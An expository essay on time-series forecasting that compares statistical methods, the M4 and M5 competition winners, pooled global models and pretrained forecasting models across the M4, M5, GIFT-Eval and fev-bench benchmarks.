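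*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) covers 61 methods. The statistical benchmark was Comb, the average of three exponential smoothing methods. None of the six pure machine learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts.

Methods that mixed the two approaches took the first two places. The winner's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's, while the sixteen best entries improved on Comb by 4.5% on average. The top two entries also produced 95% prediction intervals that contained about 95% of outcomes. The organisers knew of no earlier method whose intervals didn't considerably understate the uncertainty, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

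### ES-RNN, the winner

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, had already tried neural networks on M3. They beat the classical methods on yearly data but not on monthly data, and Smyl's own extensions of exponential smoothing were more accurate than the networks in every category. For M4, Smyl therefore combined the two approaches in ES-RNN, described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020). ES-RNN uses exponential smoothing to track each series' level and seasonal pattern, and a recurrent network shared by many series to forecast what remains.

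For monthly data, the smoothing part is

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t ,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the level and $s_t$ the seasonal factor for that month. Each monthly series has 14 parameters of its own: $\alpha$, $\beta$ and twelve starting values for the seasonal factors. There is no trend equation, because forecasting the trend is the network's job.

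Suppose a series has a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.3, so December is usually 30% above the level. This December's value is 286. Removing the seasonal effect gives $286/1.3 = 220$, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the level moves to $0.3\times220+0.7\times200 = 206$. The program then divides each value in a window of recent months by this latest level and by that month's seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. December becomes $\log(286/(206\times1.3)) = 0.066$. This step gives the network similar inputs from series of any size or seasonal shape.

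The network reads the window and returns 18 numbers, one for each future month. The program reverses the scaling:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \exp(\text{NN}_h)\times \ell_T\times s_{T+h}.$$

If the output for next June is 0.05 and June's factor is 0.9, the forecast is $1.051\times206\times0.9 = 194.9$. An output of zero would give 185.4, so the network adds 5% growth.

Smyl chose to divide by the level because simpler scaling loses information. Rescaling every series to run from 0 to 1, for example, makes one that grows from 100 to 110 look the same as one that grows from 100 to 200. Normalising by mean and standard deviation, the simplest method for pretrained models, has the same drawback.

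ES-RNN learns to remove the seasonal pattern while it trains the network, rather than beforehand. A single optimisation adjusts the network's shared weights and each series' own parameters together, so it chooses the smoothing coefficients that give the network's best forecasts. For monthly data, the network has four layers of LSTM cells, a kind of recurrent unit with a memory. The layers connect each month with the one 1, 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, respectively, so the last layer links it to the same month of the previous year.

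Several smaller choices also mattered. Penalizing jagged movements in the level kept seasonal effects out of it, and Smyl thinks the entry might not have won without this penalty. Learning in logarithms made the forecasts slightly too high, so Smyl trained with a quantile loss at the 49% level instead of the median. Smyl then averaged the forecasts from the last four or five stages of each of six to nine training runs. ES-RNN was less accurate on daily and weekly data, partly because Smyl had concentrated on the three frequencies that made up most of the competition.

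Unlike a pretrained model, ES-RNN must estimate a new series' own parameters before forecasting it. Smyl also trained a separate model for each frequency. But like a pretrained model's weights, ES-RNN's shared weights hold patterns learned from thousands of other series.

### FFORMA, the runner-up

The second-placed entry, *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), learned across series in a more limited way. Standard methods made the forecasts, and a trained model only decided how much weight each method should get. Hyndman, whose criticisms of pretrained models appear above, is one of the paper's four authors.

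Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, lists nine methods, including ARIMA, ETS, Theta, the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, and a small neural network fitted to each series separately. The ARIMA fit searches exhaustively over orders instead of using the usual stepwise search, so it is stronger than default AutoARIMA.

To learn the weights, the program cuts the end off each M4 series, runs all nine methods on the shortened series and records their errors on the part it removed. It also computes 42 features of each series, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and how noisy it is. Five features measure whether the variance changes over time, two of them after fitting a GARCH(1,1) model. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the previous ones, then convert the features into a score $a_i$ for each method. The weights are

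$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

With only two methods, scores of 0.8 for ARIMA and 0 for Theta give weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If ARIMA forecasts 120 and Theta 110, the combined forecast is 116.9.

Training minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\text{OWA}_i$, the weighted average of the methods' separate errors, rather than the error of the combined forecast, which is often smaller. Montero-Manso accepts this difference because positive weights that sum to one are less prone to overfitting than unrestricted weights.

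FFORMA learns from other series which of its nine methods tend to work on data with certain features. AutoARIMA can't learn this from one series. FFORMA still can't produce a pattern that none of the nine methods can. Its good result suggests that much of the benefit of pooling series was available without a large network.

### Current models on the M4 test period

Ebrahim and El-Kotory scored five pretrained models on part of M4, alongside the published forecasts of the competition's ten best entries. They drew 1,000 monthly series at random from the 32,581 with at least 120 past observations. Each method forecast the official 18-month test period from each series' full history. As a check, they also scored the ten entries on all 48,000 monthly series and reproduced the published results.

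The table gives the main results. The statistical combination again averages the forecasts of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA. Chronos-Bolt is an older Amazon model, TimesFM-2.5 is the predecessor of TimesFM-3, and TiRex is the original version, with 35 million weights. The last column shows each method's rank by MASE among 22 methods, averaged over the series.

| Method | Place in M4 | OWA | MASE | sMAPE (%) | Mean rank |
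|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 2 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 7.82 | 9.85 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 4 | 0.841 | 0.902 | 7.88 | 10.06 |
| ES-RNN | 1 | 0.848 | 0.907 | 7.98 | 10.72 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3 | 0.849 | 0.912 | 7.95 | 10.38 |
| TiRex | | 0.855 | 0.916 | 8.04 | 10.77 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 6 | 0.858 | 0.916 | 8.09 | 10.46 |
| Chronos-2 | | 0.860 | 0.917 | 8.11 | 10.69 |
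| TimesFM-3 | | 0.862 | 0.929 | 8.05 | 10.69 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | | 0.864 | 0.922 | 8.15 | 11.03 |
| Statistical combination | | 0.868 | 0.929 | 8.16 | 10.58 |
| AutoARIMA | | 0.891 | 0.939 | 8.50 | 11.13 |
| Chronos-Bolt | | 0.900 | 0.971 | 8.40 | 11.91 |
| AutoETS | | 0.900 | 0.966 | 8.45 | 11.82 |
| Comb, the M4 benchmark | | 0.911 | 0.982 | 8.50 | 12.65 |
| Theta | | 0.926 | 1.006 | 8.59 | 13.00 |

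On this sample, TiRex's OWA would have placed it fifth among these entries, and TimesFM-3's is level with those of the entries that placed fifth to seventh in M4. Four methods from 2018 have a lower OWA than every pretrained model. FFORMA's OWA is 9% below Comb's, and ES-RNN's is 7% below Comb's.

TimesFM-3's OWA is 0.029 lower than AutoARIMA's. Averaging AutoARIMA with AutoETS and Theta lowers the OWA by 0.023, which closes about four fifths of that gap. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's sixth-placed M4 entry was also a simple combination, the median of four automatic statistical forecasts, and it scored slightly better than TimesFM-3.

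Many of these gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the Nemenyi test, which treats two methods as different only if their mean ranks are more than 1.04 apart. FFORMA has the best mean rank, and nine other methods are within 1.04 of it: five more M4 entries, TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex and the statistical combination. FFORMA's lead of 1.28 over AutoARIMA is large enough to pass the test, but TimesFM-3 leads AutoARIMA by only 0.44. TimesFM-3 does rank distinguishably better than AutoETS, Theta and Comb.

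The order of the methods also depends on which score is used. The statistical combination has a better mean rank than any of the pretrained models but a worse OWA than four of them. Mean rank reflects how often a method does well, whereas OWA depends on the size of the errors, so a few large errors can raise it considerably.

The Nemenyi test is cautious when it compares 22 methods at once, but a more direct comparison gave a similar result. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 against five classical methods on the same 1,000 series, at up to three forecast origins a year apart. Its mean MASE was 0.914, compared with 0.923 for AutoARIMA and 0.907 for the combination. It was more accurate than AutoARIMA on 52.6% of the series and than the combination on 48.5%, but neither difference was significant. It did beat AutoETS, Theta and the seasonal naive forecast.

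The order of the leaders also depends on the sample. ES-RNN won M4 but comes third on these 1,000 series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that an entry's score on this sample could differ by 0.03 from its published monthly score, which is enough to reorder the leaders. Software settings also matter when scores are this close. TimesFM-3's OWA falls from 0.862 to 0.857 with the options used in Google's own benchmark code.

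Pretrained models did better on intervals. A common score for 80% intervals adds the interval's width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower is better. TiRex scored 4.40, Chronos-2 4.47 and TimesFM-3 4.54, compared with 4.76 for the statistical combination and 4.91 for AutoARIMA. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals were too narrow, though, and contained only 76% of outcomes. The published M4 forecasts that Ebrahim and El-Kotory used have no intervals, so the 2018 leaders are missing from this comparison. TimesFM-3's nine quantiles don't extend far enough to give the 95% intervals that M4 required.

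The sample favours methods that need a lot of data. Its series have a median history of 281 months, compared with 202 months for all M4 monthly series. Reweighting the sample to match the lengths of all eligible series barely changed the scores, but nearly a third of M4's monthly series were too short to be eligible. Shorter histories make ARIMA harder to estimate, as a later test on truncated M4 series confirms.

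### Possible training on M4

M4's test values have been public since July 2018, before any pretrained model in the table existed. Google's documented training collection for TimesFM-3 and TimesFM-2.5 excludes the M4 Monthly dataset, but the same or closely related series could appear in another dataset, and the synthetic part of the collection is undocumented. Amazon trained the original Chronos models on M4 Monthly without the final 18 months of each series, so Chronos-Bolt may have learned from these series' histories. Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not check the training data of Chronos-2 and TiRex, though Laglil and colleagues class Chronos-2 as free of test leakage on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that includes M4 Monthly. Even if no test data leaks into training, developers can still choose the design that scores best on such a benchmark.

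Training on the M4 histories is fair, since the rules allowed it and both Smyl and the FFORMA team did it. It gave them an advantage over a pretrained model that had never seen the data, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. Chronos-Bolt also trained on the histories and is the least accurate of the five pretrained models here. Exposure to the 18 test months would be a serious problem, because the 2018 competitors could not have seen them. It would make the pretrained models look better than they are, so it could explain their small lead over AutoARIMA but not their deficit to FFORMA.

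## Retail sales in the M5 competition, and why training on many series helps

The series in M4 were largely unrelated and came without dates, prices or holidays. The next competition, M5, used daily sales from one company, Walmart, and the organisers supplied much of the information a retailer has when it makes a forecast. The data science site Kaggle hosted M5 from March to June 2020, and 5,507 teams entered.

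*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data, which cover sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin from January 2011 to June 2016. There are 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and many have long runs of zeros. Adding these up by product, department, category, store and state gives another 12,350 series, for a total of 42,840 at twelve levels. Teams forecast 28 days ahead. They submitted only the product-store forecasts, and the organisers summed these to get the higher levels. Teams also had weekly prices in each store, a calendar of events such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with SNAP food benefits.

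The organisers wanted forecasts of mean rather than median sales, so they used a squared-error relative of MASE:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})^2}{\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}.$$

The M5 organizers weighted each series by its recent dollar sales and gave the twelve aggregation levels equal weight, so the single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

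### The winners' lead at each level

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, won the competition. Im's weighted score was 0.520, which is 22.4% less error than the 0.671 of the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. That benchmark fits an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model to each product-store series and adds up the forecasts to get the totals ("bottom-up" in the table). "Top-down" methods forecast total sales and divide them among the products by their recent shares.

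| Method | All levels | Total sales | Store and department | Product and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.884 |
| Second place | 0.528 | 0.186 | 0.594 | 0.907 |
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 |
| Exponential smoothing with events, top-down | 0.679 | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.917 |
| ARIMA with events, top-down | 0.691 | 0.374 | 0.787 | 0.912 |
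| Exponential smoothing, top-down | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.801 | 0.915 |
| Average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.723 | 0.522 | 0.771 | 0.907 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.796 | 0.615 | 0.856 | 0.910 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.938 | 0.917 |

The winner's error was 53% below the benchmark's on total sales but only 3.4% below it for single products in single stores. The three aggregation levels for individual products account for about 6% of the winner's overall lead. The second-placed entry was no more accurate for single products in single stores than the simple average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts.

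ARIMA probably scored poorly overall with the bottom-up method because its forecasts lacked a weekly pattern. The weekly cycle is faint in a single product's sales, so software that chooses a model for each series can easily leave it out. The summed forecasts then have no weekly cycle either, although total sales have a strong one. On individual product-store series, ARIMA is as accurate as exponential smoothing.

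Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and only about a third beat the seasonal naive forecast. Another 257 teams had submitted forecasts that would have beaten the benchmark but chose a different submission for the final ranking. The winning teams' tools were available to everyone on Kaggle, but using them did not guarantee a good forecast.

### Boosted trees on pooled sales

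Four of the five prizewinners used LightGBM, a program that trains boosted decision trees. FFORMA had used such trees in M4 to weight other methods' forecasts, but in M5 the trees produced the forecasts themselves. The training data is one large table with a row for each product on each day. Each row contains the day's sales, which the model learns to predict, and inputs such as earlier sales, the price, the weekday, any event, and labels for the product and department. A tree sorts the rows into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or whether the price has dropped, and predicts one number for each group.

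The table for one store has up to 3,049 × 1,941 rows, or 5.9 million. One brand of cereal may have had only two price cuts in five years, but the table also includes the price cuts of every other product in the store.

Im trained two sets of 110 models, with one model in each set for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store. Only one set used each day's forecast as an input for later days. The forecast for each product in each store is the simple average of the forecasts from the six models that cover it. Im fitted the models with a Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros and a few large values. Im compared versions of the method by the average and variation of their errors over the last four 28-day periods of the training data.

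Matthias Anderer, who came second, gave the trees prices and calendar information but no past sales. Anderer then scaled their forecasts so that they agreed, at the five highest levels of aggregation, with those of N-BEATS, a neural network that used only past sales. The third-placed team averaged 43 recurrent networks.

### What pooling gave, and what prices and events gave

The organisers didn't rerun the winning models without pooling or without prices, but their benchmarks give a rough idea of how much calendar information helps. Two of them add to a top-down model the number of states allowing SNAP purchases that day and whether there is a special event. This cut the error on total sales by 26% for exponential smoothing and 39% for ARIMA, and the error across all levels by 6% and 13%. Forecasts for product-store series didn't improve, but the design made a gain very unlikely. These models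 forecast total sales and split the total in fixed proportions, so an event can raise all the forecasts together but can't shift sales from one product to another. Neither model used prices, so the comparison doesn't show how much prices help.

The organisers fitted a small neural network to each product-store series separately and another to all the series at once, which is called pooling. Neither network was given prices or events. The pooled network's error was 2.4% lower on product-store series and 1.6% lower overall. With random forests, which average many trees, pooling lowered the error by 0.9% on product-store series but raised it by 5% overall. This is a weak test of pooling, because the pooled models were trained on only three short windows from each series. All four models forecast much worse overall than bottom-up exponential smoothing.

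Pooling alone thus brought gains of 1% or 2% on single products, and event data helped mainly with totals. The benchmarks don't measure the effect of combining the two, which may be how the winners gained most. A model fitted to one product has too few price cuts and holidays to estimate their effects, and pooling adds cases from other products. Makridakis and colleagues also stress the weekly pattern. Exponential smoothing had 31% less error with seasonality than without it, a larger difference than events made in either top-down comparison.

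### Why one function can replace many

Pooling should work on products that share stores, customers and holidays. M4's series had very little in common, yet its two best entries also learned across series. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) offers an explanation that doesn't require the series to be similar. Hyndman now doubts the claims made for pretrained models.

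Their first result is that a global model can reproduce any set of local forecasts. A local method fits a forecasting function $f_i$ to each series $X_i$ and forecasts $f_i(X_i)$. If two series are identical, the method must fit the same function to both and give the same forecast. Each distinct series therefore has exactly one forecast, so there is a single function $g$ with $g(X_i)=f_i(X_i)$ for every series, even if $g$ has to be a lookup table.

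The argument holds only if the global model can use each series' whole history. Suppose one product has sold 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, and a local method that finds the trend forecasts 10. Another has sold 8, 4, 6 and 8, and a local method that finds a three-day cycle forecasts 4. A global model that uses only the last three values has the same input for both products, so it must give both the same forecast, and 7 minimizes the squared error. With four values, it can distinguish the products. Global models therefore need a longer memory than local ones to match them.

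A lookup table is useless for forecasting, of course, and the proof says nothing about how to find a good $g$. The second result concerns how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Suppose there are $K$ independent series, each carrying as much information as $N$ independent observations, and errors are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a method chooses among $C$ possible ways of forecasting the whole set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

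$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{training}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

A local method that chooses among $M$ models for each of $K$ series has $C=M^K$, so $\log C = K\log M$ grows in proportion to the number of series. This growth offsets the benefit of the extra data, and the square root hardly shrinks as series are added. A global method makes one choice for the whole set, so its $C$ stays fixed and the square root shrinks towards zero as the number of series grows.

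Suppose there are 100 series, each worth 50 observations, with 1,000 candidate models per series and $\delta=0.05$. The local method chooses among $1000^{100}=10^{300}$ combinations, and its square-root term is $\sqrt{(690.8+3.7)/10{,}000}=0.26$. For a global method that picks one function out of a million, the term is $\sqrt{(13.8+3.7)/10{,}000}=0.04$. Now suppose the local models fit the training data twice as well, with an error of 0.10 against 0.20 for the global method.

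| Series | Observations in each | Bound for local models | Bound for the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.36 | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.36 | 0.20 + 0.004 = 0.20 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.20 + 0.004 = 0.20 |

The global model has the better guarantee when the series are short, despite its worse fit, but the local models have the better one when the series are long. By the same calculation, a global model could choose among $10^{300}$ functions before its guarantee became as loose as the local one. This supports using large networks, provided they train on many series.

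These guarantees are for the worst case, so a method with a looser bound can still forecast better. The bound also assumes independent series. M5's series rise and fall together, so the guarantee is weaker for Walmart's sales than for M4's mixed series, even though pooling is the more obvious choice for Walmart.

### Pooled autoregressions on real data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the idea with a deliberately crude global model. They rescaled every series, pooled them and fitted one linear autoregression by least squares, without specifying the seasonality. On the 617 monthly series of the first M competition, a version with 25 lags had a lower MASE than AutoARIMA, ETS and Theta. It has 25 coefficients for the entire dataset, while AutoARIMA estimates about 1,600 in total.

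As the theory suggests, a longer memory reduced the error, which fell by almost 30% when the model went from 12 lags to 13. With 12 lags the model can use the same month last year, but it needs the thirteenth to calculate how that month had changed from the month before, as the seasonal ARIMA model does. Local models fitted the training data better than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, so overfitting was a bigger problem for them than being too simple.

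A pooled linear model with enough lags beat the three local methods on nearly all the datasets. Two of the datasets resemble M5: one retailer's weekly profits on 115,704 products, and monthly sales of 2,674 car parts. On both, a pooled model with very few lags was already far more accurate than the local methods, and adding more lags didn't help. Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for this.

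The comparison makes pooling look better than a forecaster would find it in practice. The results cover every possible number of lags, but a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the outcomes. The comparison also tests each local method alone. Montero-Manso and Hyndman leave out combinations because a forecaster could average global models too. That is true, but it leaves their paper with the kind of "de-ensembled" baseline that Hyndman now objects to.

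### When the series differ

All 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, make a harder test. The pooled linear model could use only 12 lags because some series are very short. Its one-step MASE was 0.928, compared with 0.762 for AutoARIMA. A pooled neural network scored 0.815. Training a separate network for each frequency lowered this to 0.763, and a single network that received the frequency and other features of each series scored 0.760, about the same as AutoARIMA. Mixing unrelated data therefore reduced accuracy considerably, and the network recovered it only with information about what kind of series it was forecasting.

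Because real datasets differ in many ways at once, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated datasets to vary the length and the variety of the series separately. In some datasets all 100 series follow one equation with the same coefficients, while in others each series has its own coefficients. The table gives the average sMAPE for two kinds of equation: an autoregression on three lags, and a threshold model, which switches between different autoregressions when a recent value crosses a limit. The nonlinear pooled models are neural networks and boosted trees, and the last two columns show the best model of each type.

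| Equation | Coefficients | Length | Pooled linear | Pooled nonlinear | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Shared | 18 | 17.71 | 18.12 | 18.79 |
| Autoregression | Shared | 180 | 21.07 | 21.22 | 21.17 |
| Autoregression | Different | 180 | 21.72 | 20.88 | 19.93 |
| Threshold | Shared | 60 | 21.21 | 20.57 | 22.26 |
| Threshold | Shared | 240 | 24.50 | 23.68 | 25.10 |
| Threshold | Different | 240 | 26.67 | 25.82 | 27.16 |

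For the simple autoregression, pooling helps when the series are short and makes no difference once they have 180 observations. When every series has its own coefficients, the pooled linear model's error is 9% higher than that of a local autoregression, which has the right form and enough data. But a local model with too many coefficients forecasts very poorly on short series. With 10 lags and 18 observations, its sMAPE was 32.92.

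On the threshold series, the pooled models forecast better than the local ones even when the coefficients differ between series. One local method, a threshold model of the correct form, was the most accurate of all on a single series of 6,000 observations but the least accurate on series of 240, which are too short to estimate its coefficients well. Pooling can therefore help even when the series differ. Whether it does also depends on whether each series is long enough and simple enough for a local model to learn its pattern.

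One result gives some support to pretrained models. On the autoregressions with different coefficients, using ten lags instead of three did not change the pooled linear model's error, but it reduced the recurrent network's error from 21.78 to 20.88. A linear model applies the same coefficients to every series however many lags it has, whereas a network can treat series differently, and the longer window probably helped it distinguish between kinds of series.

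### From one company's data to every field

Pretraining goes further than Im's pooling, since the model must also forecast series it never trained on. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model trained on the target series stores the series' rule in its weights, whereas a pretrained model with fixed weights has to extract the rule from the context each time. In an AR(1) process, for example, a forecaster that knows the coefficient needs only the last value, but estimating the coefficient may take hundreds of values. A pretrained model therefore needs a long context even for a series with a short memory.

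Across 21 versions of pretrained models and 23 tasks, giving the models more past values reduced the error, but by less and less. According to the formula that Dai and colleagues fitted, a model with 100 million weights forecasting 48 steps ahead has 69% of the seasonal naive method's error with 1,024 past values and 66% with 4,096. Making the model a hundred times larger lowers the error by about 6% with 2,048 past values.

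The theory of pooling only partly covers this step. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove their results for the future of the series in the training set, or for a fresh set drawn in the same way, but not for a company whose sales behave unlike anything in the collection. A pretrained model also lacks the effects that Im's trees learned for individual products and stores. It must infer from the context how sales of a particular product in a particular Texas store respond to the Super Bowl, which comes once a year.

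### Training on simulated series alone

If pretraining mainly teaches a model to recognise patterns, the training series needn't be real. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained networks on about a billion series from a simulator built on seasonal ARIMA. Most of the team works at Amazon, which makes Chronos.

Choosing ARIMA coefficients at random doesn't work, because many combinations explode. With coefficients of 1.4 and 0.45 on the last two values, a series soon grows by 67% at every step. The simulator instead draws the factors of the autoregressive polynomial, keeping each below 1 in size, and multiplies them out. Factors of 0.9 and 0.5 give

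$$(1-0.9B)(1-0.5B)=1-1.4B+0.45B^2,$$

which means coefficients of 1.4 and −0.45 and a stable series. Next, the simulator combines two such series with different seasonal periods, such as a daily and a weekly cycle in hourly data. Finally it adds irregular noise, including sudden spikes and bursts, which produces series resembling intermittent demand.

On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, the networks trained on data generated by ARIMA equations forecast more accurately than AutoARIMA, a result Oreshkin and colleagues call "student beats teacher". On data from the earlier M competitions and a tourism competition, the results were mixed and AutoARIMA remained very strong. The researchers describe these series as more regular, relatively short and less noisy.

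AutoARIMA chooses and estimates a model but generated none of the series, so calling it a "teacher" overstates its role. The networks also trained on simulated series with mixed cycles and bursts, which a single ARIMA model cannot represent. Even on a pure ARIMA series, AutoARIMA must estimate everything from one history, while the network has been trained on a vast number of similar histories and their continuations.

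These networks never trained on a real series, so leaked test data can't explain their lead over AutoARIMA on GIFT-Eval. But the researchers could have adjusted the simulator to suit the benchmark.

### What M5 demands of a pretrained model

Leakage is a concern with M5 because the organisers released the test data in 2020, before any current pretrained model existed. Another is that TimesFM-3's point forecasts are medians, while M5's scoring favours means. If each of 100 products sells one unit on 40% of days and nothing on the others, every median is 0, so the forecasts add up to 0, while expected total sales are 40 a day. Averaging each product's nine quantiles gives 0.33, for a total of 33, which is still too low. A team that summed the medians would do badly at every level of M5, even if the model's predicted distributions were accurate. Forecasting the totals directly would work better.

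For single products, there may be little room to improve on good statistical forecasts. Of the 50 leading entries, the best on product-store series scored 0.875, and the best benchmark, an average of two exponential smoothing forecasts, scored 0.905. The entry was only 3.3% better, even though its model could learn from five years of Walmart's own sales, prices and events. A pretrained model used zero-shot has less information about these products, so a much larger lead over a good statistical average would be surprising.

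## The GIFT-Eval benchmark and the strength of its statistical baselines

TimesFM-3 was only about 3% more accurate than AutoARIMA on M4's monthly series, but on GIFT-Eval, one of the most widely used public benchmarks for pretrained models, its forecast error, measured by CRPS, is half of AutoARIMA's. Critics say the statistical models in such comparisons are often badly run. How accurate this criticism is depends largely on how often the data are recorded.

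### How GIFT-Eval scores a model

Salesforce, which also makes the Moirai models, built *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark contains 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations. The data come at ten frequencies, from one value every ten seconds to one a year. Some datasets appear at more than one frequency, and some at three horizons. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the length of the short one. There are 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon. The last 10% of each dataset is the test period, which models forecast in consecutive windows.

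For each configuration $c$, the organisers divide a model's error $E_c$ by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, and then take the geometric mean:

$$\text{score}=\left(\prod_{c=1}^{97}\frac{E_c}{E_c^{\text{seasonal naive}}}\right)^{1/97}.$$

In a geometric mean, a halved error and a doubled error cancel out. A model with ratios of 0.5 and 2 on two configurations scores 1, while the ordinary average of those ratios is 1.25.

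The benchmark divides each model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season. In the September 2026 comparison by Meyer and colleagues, TimesFM-3 has a scaled MASE of 0.667, so its typical error is a third smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. Its CRPS, scaled the same way, is 0.456. Chronos-2 has a MASE of 0.698 and a CRPS of 0.485, so the leading pretrained models have similar scores. On 15 October 2026 Mistral announced that Timestral had taken first place on both scores among 83 comparable pretrained entries.

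AutoARIMA is far behind. Using the public result files from July 2026, Chen and Wang calculated a CRPS of 0.912 for it, only 9% better than the seasonal naive forecast. N-BEATS, trained separately on each dataset, scored 0.816.

AutoETS and AutoTheta do worse still. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 methods, none of them pretrained, by CRPS on each GIFT-Eval configuration. AutoARIMA's average rank was 8.6. The seasonal naive forecast, which needs no model, averaged 9.7, ahead of AutoTheta at 10.5 and AutoETS at 10.9. In M5, by contrast, exponential smoothing had 21% less error than the seasonal naive forecast. GIFT-Eval's data may be unusually hard for these methods, or something may have gone wrong when they were run, and there is evidence for both.

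### Which data dominate the average

GIFT-Eval gives every configuration the same weight, however many series it contains. The 48,000 monthly series from M4 are a third of all the series in the benchmark, but they form one configuration. If TimesFM-3 halved its error on all of them, its overall MASE would improve only from 0.667 to 0.662.

Most of GIFT-Eval's configurations use hourly or faster data. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) count its datasets by frequency in *fev-bench*, treating each frequency of a dataset as separate. Of the 55, 25 are hourly or faster, 15 daily, 8 weekly, 5 monthly, 1 quarterly and 1 yearly. The 42 medium- and long-horizon configurations, with horizons of 480 to 900 steps, all reuse the hourly and faster data. That makes 67 of the 97 configurations hourly or faster. Only seven are monthly or slower, so the overall score is of little use to a company that forecasts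 monthly sales.

### The lead by domain

Aksu and colleagues published results by domain for the pretrained models of 2024. The table gives CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The Moirai column is the fairest test, because they retrained it on a collection that excludes the benchmark's data. The original Chronos had trained on some of that data.

| Domain | AutoARIMA | AutoTheta | Moirai, large | Chronos, large |
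|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.631 | 0.828 | 0.686 | 0.531 |
| Economics and finance | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.736 | 0.774 |
| Sales | 0.483 | 0.503 | 0.406 | 0.384 |
| Web and cloud operations | 0.924 | 0.738 | 0.742 | 0.791 |
| Energy | 0.863 | 2.290 | 0.626 | 0.659 |
| Transport | 0.790 | 1.480 | 0.502 | 0.585 |
| Nature | 0.710 | 1.030 | 0.378 | 0.433 |

Moirai's CRPS was 47% below AutoARIMA's on nature data, 36% below on transport and 27% below on energy. In economics and finance it was only 11% below, and in healthcare it was 9% above. On web and cloud data, AutoTheta scored slightly better than every version of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM in the comparison.

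The ranks that Lin and colleagues report follow the same pattern. AutoARIMA had the best average rank of the 16 methods in healthcare and the second best in economics and finance, but it ranked between 9 and 11 on nature, transport and web data. The results for healthcare and for economics and finance are less certain because healthcare has only five datasets, and economics and finance has only six, all from M4.

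In the 2024 results, the gap between pretrained and statistical models is also smaller on monthly and quarterly data. On monthly series, AutoARIMA scored 0.766, better than every version of Chronos and Moirai, and only TimesFM, at 0.738, beat it. AutoARIMA also had the lowest percentage error of any method. On the quarterly M4 data, the best pretrained model scored 0.788, slightly better than AutoTheta's 0.797.

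Today's pretrained models are better than those of 2024, but the old and new scores are on different scales. The benchmark's change log, *gift eval*, records that the organisers corrected the seasonal naive scores in July 2025. Scores within a row of the table can still be compared.

### The lead by frequency on fev-bench

A second benchmark, fev-bench, offers a more recent comparison and includes a combination of statistical forecasts. Amazon staff, some of whom also work on Chronos, built it from 96 datasets. Of its 100 tasks, 46 include covariates such as prices or weather. A model's skill score is one minus the geometric mean of its error ratios relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so a model that scores 0% is as accurate as that forecast. The Forecasting Company lists TimesFM-3 at 48.7% and Chronos-2 at 47.3%, so both have roughly half the quantile loss of the seasonal naive forecast,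 much as on GIFT-Eval.

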